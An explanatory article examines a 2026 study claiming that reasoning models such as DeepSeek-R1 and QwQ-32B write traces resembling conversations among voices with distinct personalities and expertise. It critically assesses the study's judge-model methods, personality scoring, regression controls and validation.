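# Personality and expertise differences among the simulated voices of reasoning models: the January 2026 study

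## The study and the models it compared

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, earns a reward if its final answer is correct, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of writing that led to the reward. Well-known examples are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o-series. These models do better on difficult problems than ordinary chat models, and a common explanation is that longer reasoning uses more computation.

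Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that the length of a model's reasoning only partly explains its accuracy. They report that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, resembles a conversation among several voices, which differ more in personality and expertise than the voices in the output of comparable chat models. They call such text a "society of thought", defined as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", and attribute part of the models' accuracy to it. They explicitly take no side on whether the text comes from something like a simulated group or something like a single mind that simulates one.

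Kim and colleagues cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who have argued that human reasoning evolved as a social process, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in the 1980s described intelligence as the product of many interacting agents. According to Kim and colleagues, rewarding the models for correct answers was enough to make them write in different voices, without anyone teaching them to. If that is right, research on what makes human teams work might help engineers design AI systems.

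The five authors are Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans. All except Lai work for Google, Kim as a student researcher. Kim and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026, and the submission history lists only that version. Google's research site has a different abstract, in which Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) attribute "over 60%" of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy to conversational behaviour, a figure that is not in the arXiv abstract. The site of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, has a page for *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* with a title and abstract but no type of acceptance. It is probably a workshop paper, because its web address has a different form from those of the main-conference papers in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026* dataset, a community copy of the programme. Evans opened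 a March 2026 research workshop with a talk on the study, according to IVADO's *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026).

### What the study counts

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." DeepSeek-R1's trace includes a possible wording followed by the objection "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original" and, a little later, "Wait, that's not a word." DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, wrote a single paragraph that goes through some synonyms and ends up with "hurled" and "flames", the same two words DeepSeek-R1 settled on.

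The study covers nearly 50,000 traces, far too many for people to label by hand, so Kim and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that labels or scores text. They mainly used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. The judge receives a trace along with written definitions. For some measures it counts particular behaviours, and for others it divides the trace into voices (mostly called "perspectives" in the paper) and describes each one.

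Part of that description is a personality profile on the Big Five, the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe how people differ:

- Extraversion: how outgoing someone is.
- Agreeableness: how trusting someone is, and how slow to find fault.
- Conscientiousness: how thorough and hard-working someone is.
- Neuroticism: how easily someone becomes nervous.
- Openness: how imaginative someone is.

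In a chemistry trace by DeepSeek-R1, for instance, one voice checks earlier steps for errors. The judge model rated this voice 1 for agreeableness and 5 for conscientiousness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Kim and colleagues also count four conversational behaviours in each trace:

- Question and answer: a question, followed at some later point by its answer ("Why...? Because...").
- Perspective shift: a move to a different idea, assumption or approach ("Another idea...").
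- Conflict of perspectives: disagreement with something earlier, or a correction of it ("Wait, that can't be right...").
- Reconciliation: a step that brings conflicting views together ("So perhaps both are true if...").

These definitions are broad enough that a person working alone who notices a slip and writes "wait, that can't be right" has produced a conflict of perspectives. In the sentence-rewriting example, the judge model identified only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's paragraph but counted two perspective shifts, one conflict and one reconciliation. A high count of conversational behaviours therefore does not prove that a trace contains several voices, and the two measurements should be kept separate.

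The last set of labels comes from the sociologist Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for coding what people do when they talk in small groups. Kim and colleagues call its twelve roles socio-emotional roles and sort them into four families. Asking covers requests for information, opinions or suggestions, and giving covers supplying them ("we need to..."). The positive family is agreement, solidarity and the release of tension, as in a joke; "Yes, that makes sense" in the chemistry trace counts as agreement. The negative family is disagreement, antagonism and tension. A short remark can fill several roles. At one point in the chemistry trace, a proposed name for a compound is followed by a question mark and "No." The judge model counted a request for information, a disagreement and a sign of tension.

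"Tension" in this scheme includes any expression of uncertainty. QwQ-32B's traces contain an average of 9.7 signs of tension and 3.1 disagreements each, while DeepSeek-R1's contain 3.8 signs of tension and 2.6 disagreements. Antagonism is practically absent from both. Going by these averages, most of the negative material is hesitation and the rest is open disagreement, although the paper's abstract describes "sharp back-and-forth conversation".

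### The models and the problems

The main comparison pairs each of two reasoning models with an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests but lacks the extra training in reasoning. The study pairs DeepSeek-R1 (version 0528) with DeepSeek-V3 (version 0324), both of which have 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It pairs QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, both of which have about 32 billion. Two instruction-tuned models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, serve as further comparisons and help to show whether size alone produces conversational writing. It seems not to, since Kim and colleagues found little of it in any of the four instruction-tuned models, which range from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

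The best feature of the design is that it pairs models built from the same base model, the network before anyone trains it to be an assistant. A difference between the two models in a pair can't come from size or the original training text, so it must come from what the developers did afterwards. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, because the developers also made many other changes, and instruction-tuning has its own effects on style.

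Both reasoning models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's o-series, which the paper places in the same class. The findings on personality and expertise in written traces come from two models by two developers. Kim and colleagues used smaller models for other parts of the study. They examined internal activity in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and ran the training experiments on 3-billion-parameter models.

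All six models in the main comparison attempted the same 8,262 problems, which Kim and colleagues drew from six existing benchmark suites.

| Suite | What it contains | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| BigBench Hard | 24 tasks in logic and language, such as tracking shuffled objects or evaluating Boolean expressions | 4,436 |
| MATH (Hard) | Difficult problems in algebra, geometry, probability and number theory | 1,145 |
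| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1,015 |
| MUSR | Murder mysteries, object placement and the allocation of people to teams | 710 |
| IFEval | Tests of whether a model follows exact instructions | 524 |
| MMLU-Pro | Advanced knowledge across many subjects | 432 |

More than half of the 8,262 problems come from BigBench Hard, and many of those are easy. The judge model rated Boolean expressions 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale, compared with 5.5 for GPQA's main set. An average over all the problems therefore mostly reflects short puzzles.

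The prompts contained no solved examples. The instruction-tuned models had to write out their reasoning; the prompts in the paper's examples require step-by-step reasoning between a pair of tags and include the instruction "Do not answer directly without reasoning." This makes the comparison fairer, because both kinds of model produced a trace. The traces are still very different. DeepSeek-V3's answer to the chemistry problem is a tidy list of steps with headings that ends in a guess, while DeepSeek-R1's goes back and forth over the structure of one molecule for pages.

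### The regression behind the comparisons

A longer trace has more room for questions, objections and changes of mind. If reasoning models simply write more, they will show more of every behaviour, and the finding would be trivial. Kim and colleagues deal with this through a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once. For the conversational behaviours and the roles it reads:

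$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \mu_i + \gamma \log L_{ij} + \sum_{m} \beta_m D_{m,ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*i* stands for a problem and *j* for a trace. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the behaviour occurs more than once in the trace and 0 otherwise. *D* is a set of indicators showing which model *m* wrote the trace. Each has a value for every model except the reference model, which is DeepSeek-V3 for the first pair and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for the second. *L* is the number of words in the trace. The regression uses the logarithm of *L* because a few traces are extremely long. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 100 words to 200 counts the same as an increase from 1,000 to 2,000. The constant α sets the general level, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

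The problem fixed effect, μ, gives every problem its own baseline, so the regression compares models only on the same problem. Problems differ widely, with the average trace containing about six conflicts of perspectives on GPQA's main set and about 0.5 on Boolean expressions. Every model attempted every problem, so difficulty could not have favoured any of them even without this term. The term mainly ensures that the adjustment for trace length also works within each problem, which keeps the effect of length separate from the effect of difficulty.

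For question and answer, DeepSeek-R1's coefficient β is 0.345, which means that on the same problem and at the same trace length, DeepSeek-R1 is 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show the behaviour more than once. The 95% confidence interval runs from 32.8 to 36.1 points. The regression covers 49,572 traces (six models times 8,262 problems), so the intervals are narrow throughout. Because even small differences are statistically significant, the size of a coefficient is more informative than its p-value.

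| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Perspective shift | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.012 (not significant) | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 0.191 | 0.344 |

On conflict of perspectives, the behaviour closest to the idea of an internal debate, DeepSeek-R1 does not differ reliably from DeepSeek-V3. The paper's main text gives DeepSeek-R1's coefficients for the other three behaviours, but this one appears only in a supplementary table. In raw counts, DeepSeek-R1's traces average 3.2 conflicts and DeepSeek-V3's average 1.5. This gap may vanish in the regression because DeepSeek-R1's traces are longer, or because a yes-or-no outcome ignores how far a count exceeds one. QwQ-32B shows a large difference in both the regression and the raw counts. The claim that reasoning models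 show more conflict of perspectives therefore holds clearly for only one of the two pairs.

The adjustment for length can err in either direction. It assumes that a behaviour becomes more likely with length at the same fixed rate in all six models. When nearly all of a reasoning model's traces are longer than its counterpart's, few can be compared at the same length, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A conversational manner may also make traces longer, in which case holding length constant would remove part of the difference that Kim and colleagues want to measure.

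The outcome for personality and expertise is a diversity score rather than a yes or no, so a coefficient is a difference in that score, not in percentage points. Longer traces might contain more voices, and the number of voices can affect the spread of their scores. Kim and colleagues therefore hold the number of voices constant when they compare personality diversity.

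## How the judge model finds and profiles the voices

The traces carry no speaker labels, so the judge model has to estimate even the number of voices. Kim and colleagues give the judge the full text of a trace and ask how many voices it contains. In the same response, the judge answers a ten-item personality questionnaire as each voice and writes a short description of each voice's expertise. In a follow-up prompt, they ask the judge to assign every stretch of the trace to one of those voices.

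The prompt contains only the instructions and the trace, without the correct answer to the problem or the name of the model that wrote the trace. The judge therefore can't favour a model for its name or find more variety in a trace because its answer is right, though it could still recognise a model by its style.

### What counts as a new voice

The prompt defines a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role within the text" and lists seven kinds of sign that one may be present:

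- transitional words and phrases, such as "however", "but", "alternatively", "wait", "let me check" and "actually"
- moves from one role to another, such as from calculation to checking, error correction or summary
- changes of purpose or approach
- corrections and second thoughts
- moves between subproblems
- domain knowledge
- personality traits

The judge has to apply the definition consistently, "treating each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives". A voice can return later, so a trace may contain many more boundaries than voices.

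This definition is as broad as those of the conversational behaviours. A student who sets up an equation, solves it and then checks the result could count as three voices. Reasoning models often check and correct their work, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that links the models' frequent use of "wait", "but" and "however" to these habits. The prompt will therefore tend to produce higher voice counts for reasoning models' traces, even if the traces have nothing else in common with a conversation. It's safer to read the number of voices as the number of different jobs the judge identified in the text than as evidence of a conversation.

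The list is also partly circular. Personality and domain knowledge are among the signs the judge uses to separate voices, and it then describes those same traits. Voices separated partly by personality will tend to get different personality scores. The judge also profiles all the voices of a trace in one response, which makes it easy to contrast them, for example by following a careful planner with a harsh critic. Neither problem can create a difference between models on its own, because the judge uses the same prompt for all six. But both could enlarge a difference, because text full of corrections and changes of approach offers more places to divide it into voices.

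### The personality questionnaire

The questionnaire is the BFI-10, a short form of the Big Five Inventory that Rammstedt and John published in English and German in *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (2007). It is meant to save time, since standard Big Five questionnaires are too long for many surveys. People finish it in about a minute, according to *10 Item Big Five Inventory (BFI-10)* (2013), a validation study with a large, representative sample.

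Each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who..." and has five possible answers, from "Disagree strongly" (1) to "Agree strongly" (5). Every trait has two items. Agreeing with one raises the score, and agreeing with the other lowers it.

| Trait | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | is outgoing, sociable | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | is generally trusting | tends to find fault with others |
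| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | gets nervous easily | is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | has an active imagination | has few artistic interests |

Before combining the two answers, the scorer reverses the one in the right-hand column, so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and so on. If *a* is the answer to the item that raises the score and *r* is the answer to the item that lowers it, the score for the trait is:

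$$T = \frac{a + (6 - r)}{2}$$

Kim and colleagues average the two answers for each trait, which gives scores from 1 to 5. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets 3 on every trait, the middle of the scale, because the two answers score 5 and 1. A scoring key from the textbook publisher Macmillan uses the sum instead, which ranges from 2 to 10 but contains the same information.

Readers can work out the judge's answers from an extreme score. The critical verifier in the chemistry trace scored 1 on agreeableness, so the judge must have strongly disagreed that this voice is "generally trusting" and strongly agreed that it "tends to find fault with others". Middle scores are more ambiguous, because a 3 may mean two neutral answers or two strong ones that cancel out.

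With only two items per trait, the scores are coarse: there are nine possible values, half a point apart. In people, the scale works reasonably well for its length. The 2013 validation study found its psychometric properties (chiefly reliability and validity) "sufficient". Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2014), in *Big Five Inventory (BFI-10)*, also judge it reliable and valid, but describe the result as a "rough measurement" of an individual's personality. The psychologist Gosling, in *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)*, reports an unpublished comparison of three very short Big Five scales, including this one. All three agreed about equally well with a much longer questionnaire given several weeks later.

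All of this evidence comes from people describing themselves, whereas in Kim and colleagues' study a language model answers on behalf of a voice that may consist of a few scattered paragraphs about a molecule. The text provides some evidence for certain items. For example, a passage that keeps looking for errors suggests a fault-finding, thorough person. But such a passage contains almost nothing about artistic interests or sociability, and the judge isn't allowed to answer "can't tell". It could choose the neutral option but often doesn't. It gave the critical verifier the lowest possible extraversion score, which requires strong agreement that this voice is reserved and strong disagreement that it is sociable. The judge probably relied on a stereotype of what critics are like.

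The reason for using such a short questionnaire is also weaker with a language model, which doesn't get tired or quit partway through. The study could have used a longer version with more items per trait, which would have needed more computation over nearly 50,000 traces but produced finer scores.

### Expertise and turns

The judge writes a short free-form description of each voice's expertise. The prompt covers both "domain expertise and cognitive function", and a description can emphasise either. Kim and colleagues give the example "Theoretical Physicist specializing in model abstraction", which names a field. In the chemistry trace, the descriptions mostly name a job within the solution, such as planning or checking. All five voices there work on the same chemistry, so the differences in their "expertise" reflect division of labour more than knowledge of different subjects.

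In the last step, the judge divides the trace into turns. For each turn, it gives the voice's number and copies the first ten words exactly, so that software can find where the turn begins. The instructions also require it to treat "moderator interjections" and short time warnings as separate segments. A model's reasoning has neither, but this requirement makes sense for the recorded human debates on which Kim and colleagues tested the judge. They seem to have used the same wording for both.

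The personality scores and expertise descriptions are set before the turns are assigned, so a mistake in assigning turns doesn't change them. However, a reader can only see what text a profile refers to by looking at its assigned turns.

### Five voices in a chemistry trace

The longest worked example in the paper is DeepSeek-R1's attempt at a chemistry question. The question describes four reactions in a row and asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the final product contains. The judge found five voices and gave them these scores:

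| Voice | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Associative expert | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Visualizer | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Critical verifier | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pragmatist | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

The planner breaks the problem into steps and predicts what each reaction will do. In its opening turn, it lists the answer choices and identifies the starting compound. The associative expert recalls similar reactions, beginning its turns with phrases like "I recall" and "Upon searching my memory". The visualizer tries to build and name the molecules ("Let's sketch it") but struggles, producing one long chemical name after another, several ending in "or something". This presumably explains its neuroticism score of 5. The critical verifier rechecks earlier assumptions. According to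 its profile, the pragmatist thinks about the problem-solving process, considers the multiple-choice options and makes the final decision.

Part of the trace does read like a useful exchange, in which the model examines an objection and ends up with better grounds for its original idea. The model has to work out what an unfamiliar compound turns into in the first reaction. In one turn, the associative expert recalls that a similar compound based on benzene produces a reactive molecule called o-xylylene. The next turn, which the judge gave to the verifier, notes that the compound in the question isn't based on benzene, then works through the reaction and finds that the product would be o-xylylene anyway. The visualizer's turn confirms the structure, and the trace continues with "Yes, that makes sense."

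Elsewhere the boundaries look more mechanical. The judge split the part of the trace printed in the supplement into more than 50 turns and gave 15 of them to the critical verifier. Eight of those 15 begin with "But" and two with "Actually", both of which are on the prompt's list of signs. No other voice has a turn that begins with "But". Such words often do introduce an objection, so a good reader would produce some of this pattern too. One of the verifier's turns, though, consists entirely of "But with two equivalents, likely two additions", which repeats the conclusion of the planner's turn just before it and contains no criticism apart from the word "But".

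In another case, the judge assigned the same idea to two different voices. A verifier turn that begins "Upon second thought" suggests that the puzzling compound may be the same as another compound. Some turns later, a passage that begins "I found a better way" suggests this again, with the same chemical name, but the judge gave it to the pragmatist. The verifier scores 1 for agreeableness and 5 for conscientiousness, while the pragmatist scores 3 and 2. Their profiles are far apart, but the only real difference between these passages is how they open.

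The profiles still have some meaning, because recalling a known reaction and checking whether it applies are different activities, and the trace clearly contains both. But the example doesn't show that each activity belongs to a stable character with its own personality. The judge may instead be describing the tone of a type of sentence. The printed excerpt also stops during the second reaction, before DeepSeek-R1 reaches an answer, so it doesn't show whether the back and forth helped.

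DeepSeek-V3 attempted the same problem, and the judge found a single voice in its trace, with scores of 1.5 for extraversion, 3.5 for agreeableness, 5 for conscientiousness, 2 for neuroticism and 3.5 for openness. At the first step, DeepSeek-V3 writes that the structure of the product "is unclear", and it continues without working out the structure. The trace ends with a guess of 8, which is wrong.

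The judge's count of one voice in DeepSeek-V3's trace is still a little surprising. The prompt's list of signs includes moves between subproblems, and the trace marks each one with a heading. The judge could have found several voices here too if it had followed its instructions literally. It seems to have given more weight to hesitation and contradiction, which the trace lacks. That is arguably closer to the ordinary idea of a conversation, but it means the written definition doesn't fully determine the count.

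The supplement describes this chemistry voice as having "Expertise in creative writing and linguistic analysis". DeepSeek-V3's voice in the sentence-rewriting example has exactly the same description, although the two voices have different personality scores. This looks like an editing slip. It doesn't affect the comparison between the models, because any trace with only one voice gets a diversity score of zero.

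### Seven voices for one sentence

In the sentence-rewriting example, the judge found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace. Kim and colleagues single out two. A "creative ideator", with the highest openness and extraversion of the seven, comes up with new wordings. A "semantic fidelity checker", with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, makes sure they don't stray from the original and raises the objection to "deep-seated". Judging by their turns, the other voices have equally narrow jobs. One keeps returning to what the instruction to "rewrite" permits, another comments on tone and redundancy, and another announces the final choice several times.

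Kim and colleagues also had the judge label the socio-emotional roles turn by turn in this example, and some of the labels are plainly wrong. The judge labeled both "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze" and "Final decision: 'I hurled my hatred into the flames'" as displays of antagonism. No voice in the trace is hostile to anybody. The hatred is in the sentence that the model has to rewrite, and the judge labeled it as the voice's own attitude. Antagonism is so rare overall that this mistake can't be common. But the personality questionnaire also requires the judge to separate what a text is about from how its writer behaves, and a short turn contains little evidence for doing so.

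The example also contains an error in how the trace was divided into turns. Late in the trace, a single turn by the voice that proposes wordings repeats a long passage that the judge had already divided among several voices. Turns are marked by their first ten words, and two of the model's suggestions, one ending in "the fire" and the other in "the roaring fire", begin with the same ten. The software probably matched the later turn to the earlier place and copied everything in between. The repeated passage then received its own labels, including five conflicts of perspectives. The main analysis counts behaviours over whole traces, so this duplication should affect only the printed example.

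The single voice in DeepSeek-V3's paragraph scores 5 for openness, 5 for conscientiousness and middling or low on the other traits. The judge describes it as taking the sentence apart, thinking of alternatives, criticising redundant wording and assembling the result. In DeepSeek-R1's trace, the judge divides much the same jobs among several voices. DeepSeek-V3 reports its deliberation in the past tense ("I considered", "I chose"), while DeepSeek-R1 writes out each proposal and objection as it comes. The judge evidently treats a job as a separate voice when the model performs it in the text, and as one of a single voice's skills when the model only reports having done it.

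## How far the judge's voices can be trusted

The only direct test of the judge's ability to tell voices apart uses human speech. Kim and colleagues took 1,196 conversations, each with two to eight speakers, from transcripts of the public debate series Intelligence Squared. They removed the transcripts' speaker labels and merged each conversation into one block of text, so that it looked like a reasoning trace. The judge then had to work out how many people were speaking, where each turn began and which turns belonged to the same person.

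The judge's counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers and 0.89 with the true number of turns. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of two lists matches, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. It ignores the size of the numbers, so a judge that always counted two speakers too many would still score 1. The judge can therefore tell a conversation with many speakers from one with few, which is most of what a comparison between models needs. But any single count, such as the seven voices in the sentence-rewriting trace, may still be inaccurate.

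### Matching voices to speakers

Kim and colleagues also measured how many words the judge assigned to the right person. This takes an extra step, because the judge only numbers its voices and doesn't name them. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla speak 1,000 words between them, and the judge divides the words like this:

| | Ana's words | Ben's words | Carla's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | 310 | 50 | 20 |
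| Voice 2 | 30 | 200 | 90 |
| Voice 3 | 10 | 60 | 230 |

There are six ways to pair three voices with three speakers. Pairing voice 1 with Ana, voice 2 with Ben and voice 3 with Carla matches 310 + 200 + 230 = 740 words to the right speaker, more than any other pairing does, so the accuracy is 74%. The study used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best pairing without trying them all. This saves a lot of work with eight speakers, because there are 40,320 possible pairings.

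The judge's accuracy was 82% with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The method pairs voices with speakers in whichever way gives the highest score, so even a poor judge gets some words right. With two voices and two speakers, the score can't fall below 50%, and a judge that assigned the whole text to one voice would score the most talkative speaker's share of the words. Kim and colleagues report that the judge did well above chance at every group size, but with four speakers it still assigned almost a third of the words to the wrong speaker. The paper's text gives no accuracy for larger groups, although its two longest worked examples have five and seven voices.

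The overall accuracy of 73% is an average weighted by how many voices the judge found in the reasoning traces. It estimates the judge's accuracy on traces only if a trace is as easy to divide into voices as a debate, which is doubtful. Debaters argue for opposite sides, refer to their opponents and answer a moderator who calls on them by name, and all of these clues stay in the text when the labels are removed. The debates are also public, so the judge model may have seen labelled transcripts during training.

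### What the debates leave untested

Every conversation in the test has at least two real speakers, so the test can't measure how often the judge would split one person's text into several voices when that person hesitates, changes approach and corrects mistakes. This is the most important case for a reasoning trace.

The debate test provides some indirect evidence of whether the judge splits one speaker into several voices. If the judge had split Ana's speeches between a "planner" and a "critic", the pairing could match only one of those voices to Ana, and the words in the other would count as errors. An accuracy of 82% with two speakers limits how often this can have happened. But the judge can use real changes of speaker in a debate, which are larger than the changes of tone within one speech, while a text by one author has only the smaller changes.

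The judge sometimes finds only one voice in a trace. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an online essay, estimates from one of the study's charts that reasoning models average 2.9 voices per trace and instruction-tuned models 1.4. If the second estimate is right, the judge must have found a single voice in at least 60% of the instruction-tuned models' traces. So the judge can recognise a tidy monologue, but it is still unknown whether it can recognise an untidy one.

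Kim and colleagues checked two other measures, the conversational behaviours and the socio-emotional roles, by comparing the judge's counts with those of one human rater and a second language model, GPT-5.2. The average intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.756 with the human and 0.875 with GPT-5.2. Among the four behaviours, agreement with the human was highest for conflict of perspectives (0.864) and lowest for question and answer (0.634). The sample seems to have been 80 traces, 50 of them from the training experiments with a small model. These figures are respectable, but they show only that a person who applies the same broad definitions gets similar counts, not that the definitions identify a conversation. The judge also agreed more with GPT-5.2 than with the human, which may mean that the two models interpret text in some of the same ways.

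Neither the methods nor any of the eleven supplementary tables includes a human count of the voices in a trace or a human rating of their personalities to check the judge against. The debates can't provide a check on personality either, because the transcripts come with biographies of the speakers but no personality tests. The biographies did allow a check on expertise, in which the variety in the judge's descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the variety in the biographies.

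*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* calls the personality results "interesting but not in any way definitive" for this reason, which seems right. The debates are weaker evidence that the judge identifies voices correctly than the essay suggests, because a debate is so unlike someone working through a chemistry problem alone.

Better evidence on personality would be easy to collect. Several people could fill in the questionnaire for the same voices, or the judge could profile the same trace several times to show how much its scores vary. The debates could also provide a check, because some debaters probably appear in more than one of the 1,196 conversations, and a reliable judge should give the same person similar scores each time.

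### Do "wait" and "but" create the voices?

Reasoning models often write "wait" and "but", and the judge's prompt lists these words among the signs of a new voice. If the judge started a new voice at each of them, the number of voices would only measure how often the words appear, and the finding would be circular.

Two examples in the supplement show that the judge doesn't simply count words like "but" and "wait". DeepSeek-V3's answer to the chemistry problem contains "but" three times, and the judge found one voice in it. In the training experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B learned to play Countdown, an arithmetic game. One of its traces contains one "but" and no "wait", yet the judge found two voices.

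One of these voices tries out sums, and the other comments on them with remarks such as "We are still not finding a solution" and "Again, no luck". The judge described the second voice as an expert in "metacognition and logical assessment" that looks for patterns of failure and decides whether the puzzle has a solution. Kim and colleagues present the pair as "two distinctive simulated personas" that recognise that they are a group by writing "we".

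The trace itself supports a much plainer reading. Mathematicians who work alone also write "we", and anyone who tries eight sums without success might say "no luck". The second voice, the supposed evaluator, also does very little evaluating. It doesn't notice when the trace gives 164 as the result of adding 66, 44 and 56 and subtracting 3, then gives 163 for the same calculation in a different order. It ends by suggesting that the puzzle may be impossible. The puzzle has a solution, 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14, but the model never tried multiplying.

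The personality profiles in this example also seem unreliable. The paper's main text describes one of the two voices as high in openness and extraversion and mentions a neurotic element. But in the supplement, both voices have low scores of 2 or less for extraversion and 2 for neuroticism.

So the judge seems to separate reasoning roles, such as calculating, checking and commenting, and to treat words like "but" as clues that the role has changed. This weakens the objection that it simply counts words, but a broader problem remains. Changes of role are also on the prompt's list, and earlier research had already linked reasoning models to checking and backtracking. The measurement is reasonable if "voice" means only "reasoning role", but then the finding is close to what that research had established. The judge's count can't show that a voice is something like a speaker, because the prompt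 doesn't require evidence of one.

The existing traces are enough to test how much individual words affect the judge's count. One could delete only the opening "But" or "Wait" from sentences in DeepSeek-R1's traces and have the judge count again. Without its "But", the verifier's turn that only repeats the planner's conclusion might well have been assigned to the planner. A second test would add such words to DeepSeek-V3's tidy paragraphs, and a third would leave the traces unchanged but remove the list of words from the judge's prompt. If the gap between the models remained in all three tests, the objection about words would no longer hold.

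Kim and colleagues could answer the objection with the debate results, where the judge recovered most of the speakers even though debaters say "but", "actually" and "however" in the middle of their own speeches. This is good evidence that the judge can ignore such words when it has better clues. Traces lack those clues, so the debate results are only weak evidence about how the judge handles them.

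The study also has evidence from inside a model, which doesn't depend on the judge's list of signs. In a small Llama model, traces by DeepSeek-R1 activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise than traces by instruction-tuned models did. This makes it less likely that the whole difference comes from the judge's prompt. But the analysis doesn't divide each trace into voices, so it can't confirm how many there are or which text belongs to which voice. The traces fed to the small model also contain the hesitant wording that may influence the judge.

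### The missing control

The study lacks a sample of untidy reasoning known to come from one person. Psychologists have long collected such material by asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem. The transcripts are full of false starts and corrections, much like reasoning traces.

In a good version of this control, volunteers would think aloud alone on some of the study's problems, and pairs would solve others together. The judge would receive both kinds of transcript without labels, along with DeepSeek-R1 traces of about the same length. If it found one voice in most of the solo transcripts and two in most of the joint ones, its counts for DeepSeek-R1 would be far more convincing. If it found about three voices in the solo transcripts, the study's main contrast would be between thinking as it happens and a cleaned-up account of it. The Countdown example suggests that the judge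 would often find more than one voice in the solo transcripts.

The debate transcripts offer a quicker but weaker test. Kim and colleagues could join all of one debater's speeches together and ask the judge how many people are speaking. An answer above one would be a clear reason to doubt the judge's counts, but a correct answer would show little, because a debater's speeches are more polished than thinking aloud.

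There is some reason to expect that one person's thinking can pass for a conversation. *InnerPond* (2026) describes a system in which people set up dialogues between sides of themselves, played by AI agents. One participant paired a self that wanted a stable life with one that was sensitive to other people's opinions. Another said after watching a dialogue that "this is how I've been thinking", and a third compared it to a mental "chain of thought". But the participants had chosen the selves, the dialogues were about personal dilemmas rather than science problems, and the system is built to produce dialogue. Their remarks show that people can recognise their own thoughts in several voices, but not how many voices a judge would find in a transcript of those thoughts.

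### What a voice might be

Even a perfect count of the voices would not establish what they are. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether they are a simulated group or a single mind simulating one. They doubt that the distinction is clear, because some theories hold that an individual mind develops by taking in conversations with others. They cite the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin and the sociologists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead for this idea.

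Their position is less neutral than it sounds, since both options involve a simulated discussion. A further possibility is that the model simulates no speakers at all and has simply learned that certain phrases help. "Wait" may work as a cue to check the last step without anyone, real or simulated, having said it. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* includes this among three explanations that it considers consistent with the evidence:

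- The model has learned patterns of speech that are useful for reasoning and only superficially resemble a conversation.
- The model has internal representations of reasoners with different roles, which exchange ideas in some real sense.
- The model forms several hypotheses and strategies, and combining them into one text makes the result look like a conversation.

Kim and colleagues don't consistently avoid the word "personas", which suggests people, though the essay praises them for writing about "perspectives" instead. They refer to two "simulated personas" in the Countdown trace, and they remark in their discussion section that most of DeepSeek-R1's personas were "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working". They also conclude there that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies". In a post that the essay quotes, Evans, a co-author, announced the study with the stronger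 claim that the models "spontaneously generate internal debates among simulated agents".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, goes further still in *Import AI 444*. He connects the study to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which argued that language models are best understood as simulators. On this view, a model that learns to predict many kinds of text has to learn how the things behind the text behave, including people. Clark concludes that language models "are becoming alive", in the narrow sense that to solve hard problems they must simulate a world that may include other perspectives or minds.

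The study doesn't support that "must". It found more conversational writing on harder problems, but that writing could be helpful or a by-product of difficulty. Clark also describes DeepSeek-V3 as a base model in which these results don't appear, but the version in the study had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show that conversational writing was absent before that tuning. Clark introduces the study with a personal habit of looking at hard problems from several perspectives to check for bias, which is something one mind does alone.

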